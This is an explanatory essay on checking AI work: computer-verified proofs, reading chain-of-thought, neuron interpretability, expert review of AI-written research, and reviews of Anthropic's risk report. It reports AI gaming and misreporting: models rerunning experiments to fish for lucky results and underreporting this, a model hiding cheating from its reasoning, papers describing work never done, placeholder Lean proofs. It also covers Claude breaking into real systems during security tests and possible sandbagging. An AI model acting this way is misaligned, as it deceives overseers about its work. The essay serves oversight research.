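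Tyler Burge draws a different conclusion in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argues that people are entitled to believe a message they understand unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this can apply to a computer's output as well as to what other people say. On this view, someone who understands the four colour theorem can know it from a computer without following the proof, much as a student knows a theorem from a textbook. That seems right about the kernel, but it gives too much credit to an AI's own claims, which there are standing reasons to doubt, such as Wen and colleagues' results on training with human approval.

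In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey (2024) accept that an opaque AI can't give people mathematical knowledge just by announcing a result. But they argue that it can provide that knowledge if people attach a proof checker that automates human methods of checking, even when nobody can survey the proof. Their argument fits the Riemann case almost exactly, although they wrote two years before it.

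In December 2026 Duede and Silvia De Toffoli defended the view that a proof must be intelligible. The two positions are compatible if people can know that a theorem is true without yet having a proof of it. There are good reasons to reserve the word "proof" for arguments people can understand. The mathematician William Thurston held that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding, and a theorem that comes without it gives them little to use on the next problem. Someone also has to take responsibility for a proof. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author has traditionally been the person who can answer questions about the work and would be embarrassed by a mistake. On November 20 nobody could fully answer questions about the Riemann proof.

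The main difficulty for this view is saying who must find the proof intelligible. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read it all. If one person must be able to follow a whole proof, that theorem probably had no proof, though mathematicians have relied on it for decades. If it is enough that a community could follow the proof given plenty of time, Alpöge's 17 million lines may have qualified from the start, since people can examine every step.

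Intelligibility is also a poor guide to correctness. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees worked on it for years and reportedly said they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computations. Hales removed the doubt by having a proof assistant check a formal version. Making the argument easier to read might not have done so. Buzzard points out that OpenAI had to retract three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

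Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it, and that formal verification could not replace this social process. The Riemann case partly supports them. Dozens of people spent the first day compiling code, comparing statements and publishing their results so that others could repeat the checks, and the rest of the profession relied on them, but none of that work involved reading the argument.

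Such a process can be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for one who also needs to know what else the argument shows or whether it would still work after a small change to the problem. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, requires someone to take responsibility for each paper and, separately, to disclose how much of it they understand.

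## Checking AI reasoning and research where no formal test exists

Lean, which checks proofs, can't check a plan to shorten hospital waiting lists or a paper on how to train AI. To judge such work, an overseer can read what the AI wrote while working, look inside its network, or ask experts to assess the result. Researchers tried all three methods on real systems in 2026.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

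Leading language models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is mostly in ordinary language, and the model can look back at what it has written so far as it continues. On a hard problem, the text therefore works like scratch paper. This is some reason to expect it to contain the model's real reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is legible if people can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It can be one without the other. For example, if a manager hires someone on a hunch and then writes a tidy list of reasons, the list is legible but not faithful.

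Reading a model's reasoning can reveal things that its final report leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training AI. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good if only the best result is counted. For example, if a useless method scores 50 on average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will typically score almost 52. In the transcript, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

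However, models don't always write down what influenced them. For the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer in multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so we may learn little from these figures about long calculations that it has to write down. But an overseer often wants to know about influences like these hints.

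Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who want to learn from the reasoning therefore have a good reason not to reward or punish what it contains.

Newer models may also rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some experimental designs pass lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. If leading models adopted such designs, there might be no written reasoning to read.

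Reasoning that a model doesn't write down may still use human concepts, just as a person can multiply 17 by 6 in their head without leaving notes. In Rost's terms, the models are becoming more opaque, but this doesn't show that they are becoming less comprehensible. For an overseer with nothing to read, the distinction matters only if some other method can recover the reasoning.

Even honest text helps only if somebody reads it, and companies now leave much of that reading to AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million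 transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search worked, but only for incidents like those people already knew about. Anthropic also relied on Claude to check Claude's behavior in this search.

### Looking for nameable concepts inside a network

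Overseers would depend less on what a model writes if they could read its internal workings. A neuron in a network combines many numbers into one and passes the result on. If every neuron stood for something people could name, the neurons' activity would show what the model was taking into account.

In 2023 most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

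Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, now thinks he and others misread this evidence. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many neurons that look muddled seem to have started with one idea and spread to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

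Anthropic published similar results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its effect on the output explains the connection, because it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

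A story that fits a few examples is easy to invent, so labels for neurons need testing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave another model a written description of a neuron and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based only on the descriptions, which repaired about 73% of the repairable damage.

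These results seem to support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that networks contain few or no alien concepts, but researchers can label only what they recognise. Park gives the example of a small network that had learned to add numbers and keep the remainder, as people do with hours on a clock. Without being given a method, it had learned to turn addition into rotation. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 7 becomes 270° + 210° = 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock. The researchers could decode this because they knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. Someone who didn't might have seen only meaningless patterns of numbers and called them alien, although they could have understood them after a course in mathematics.

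The neurons Cammarata doesn't understand are the obvious place to look for any alien concepts in these models, but many neurons that once looked unintelligible turned out to have ordinary explanations. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. More recently, his tools reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had several unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tools missed because they analyzed only earlier words.

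A familiar label could also conceal an alien concept. For example, a neuron might respond to a feature that nobody has noticed and that occurs mainly in contracts. The label "contracts" would predict the neuron's firing well on random text, most of which has nothing to do with contracts, but it would miss what the neuron detects. A harder test would use only contracts and check whether the label predicts which ones make the neuron fire.

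A thought may also involve a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Reading the labels for one token in the largest model would take about ten eight-hour days at one label a second. The reader might recognise every label and still not know what the combination meant, much as the grandmasters knew all the parts of AlphaZero's plans without seeing the plans.

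All these studies used models whose internal workings are public. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' private models. The results are also much weaker evidence about a system that learns from protein data or by playing against itself, rather than from human writing.

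Incomplete labels can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. This is a small step towards eliciting latent knowledge, though people already had words for the hidden behaviours.

### Judging AI research

Research is a good test of oversight because its results are hard to grade automatically and other people build on them. So far, experts have usually been able to tell that research done by AI was poor.

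In its test, Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It compared the models' methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for that. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

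Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or were not new, though neither write-up was exactly false. Owen and Bye caught this because they could measure the results, compare them with a known success and read the transcripts. They conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

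In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors, who knew the questions better than almost anyone, then graded the AI's papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1, both of which meant rejection.

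One question was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data a model learned from. The AI tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A non-expert can understand the error, but it may take an expert to find it in a paper that Nguyen described as full of "irrelevant engineering details".

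Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the AI had hidden or misrepresented its results. It had dropped its more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch had given its models a score to raise, which may have made them more likely to rely on lucky reruns.

AI reviewers had also read drafts of both papers and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the AI revising the papers mostly responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have been equally harsh about any paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers judged some AI-written papers good enough for a workshop, or nearly so, but nobody had compared those reviewers' verdicts with human decisions.

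In a larger trial, *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

An overseer can look for problems like these without being as clever as the AI. Comparing a paper with its records takes patience and access, and should still work for far more capable systems, provided the records are genuine.

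A researcher's choices can be hard to judge when they look strange. David Africa, who reviewed the other AI paper for Kirgis and colleagues, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He was very probably right that they were bad. But AlphaGo's move 37 also looked strange to experts and proved to be a strong move, and the value of a research direction can take far longer to emerge than the result of a game. If an AI were a better researcher than its reviewers, some of its best choices would seem bizarre to them, and they would need a way to distinguish those choices from bad ones.

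Reviewers are not very consistent even when judging human work. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Africa and Nguyen were probably more reliable than these committees, because they had spent months on the same questions. Few reviewers have that experience, and none do when an AI works on a question nobody has studied. Each review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers.

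### Tasks with and without an automatic score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training is a likely reason. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems and reward the programs that pass their tests, but there is no quick test for whether a research question is worth asking. All three also co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so that study and their view are not independent evidence.

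AI is getting better at some open-ended work too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average. An Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. The two trials used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast AI is improving.

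If the gap lasts, it would partly help oversight, because AI would most outperform people where they can best check its work. But developers might close the gap with a poor substitute for a real test, such as human approval. Wen and colleagues found that this can teach a model to produce work that only looks right.

To open more of AI's reasoning to real tests, Park argues that when the reasoning has serious consequences, the AI should have to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a machine can check. For the research in Epoch's test, such a claim might be "this method beats the old one by two points on average over 20 runs, and here are all the runs". A simple program could confirm that from the records, and having to list every run would make it much harder to report only the best one. But the program couldn't confirm that the method was new or important.

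Putting claims into a checkable form can also go wrong. Park describes an attempt to have an AI translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the mathematics the proof needed, and the AI filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a version by assuming two of the deepest results the proof relied on. People had to understand the mathematics to see what each version had left out. Park argues that countries need to keep training people who can do this, and that they should work in public institutions with their own access to AI systems. He is arguing for more mathematics funding, but his examples support him, as does the clock-like network.

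### Judging whether a model is safe

Whether an AI is safe is perhaps the most important question that no proof assistant can settle. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

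Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on its safeguards and its efforts to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The easiest safety argument to check is that an AI isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. The AI's intentions don't matter if it can't do the harm, and an overseer who is better than the AI at a task can watch it try and fail. This argument has weak points even now, because a model could fail on purpose. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have more hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it thinks. Once a model is clearly capable of causing a catastrophe, the overseer needs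 evidence that it won't, including in situations unlike any test.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had to rely on the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It also asked Claude to comment on the risk assessment. Claude's comments could help find mistakes, but they are not independent evidence that Claude is safe.

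The argument from limited capability may not hold much longer. METR had much greater access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

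Anthropic has a further threshold, which is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation, and she thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already met the threshold. If she is right, Anthropic may soon have to rest its case on alignment and safeguards, the parts Jurkovic and colleagues were least willing to rely on.
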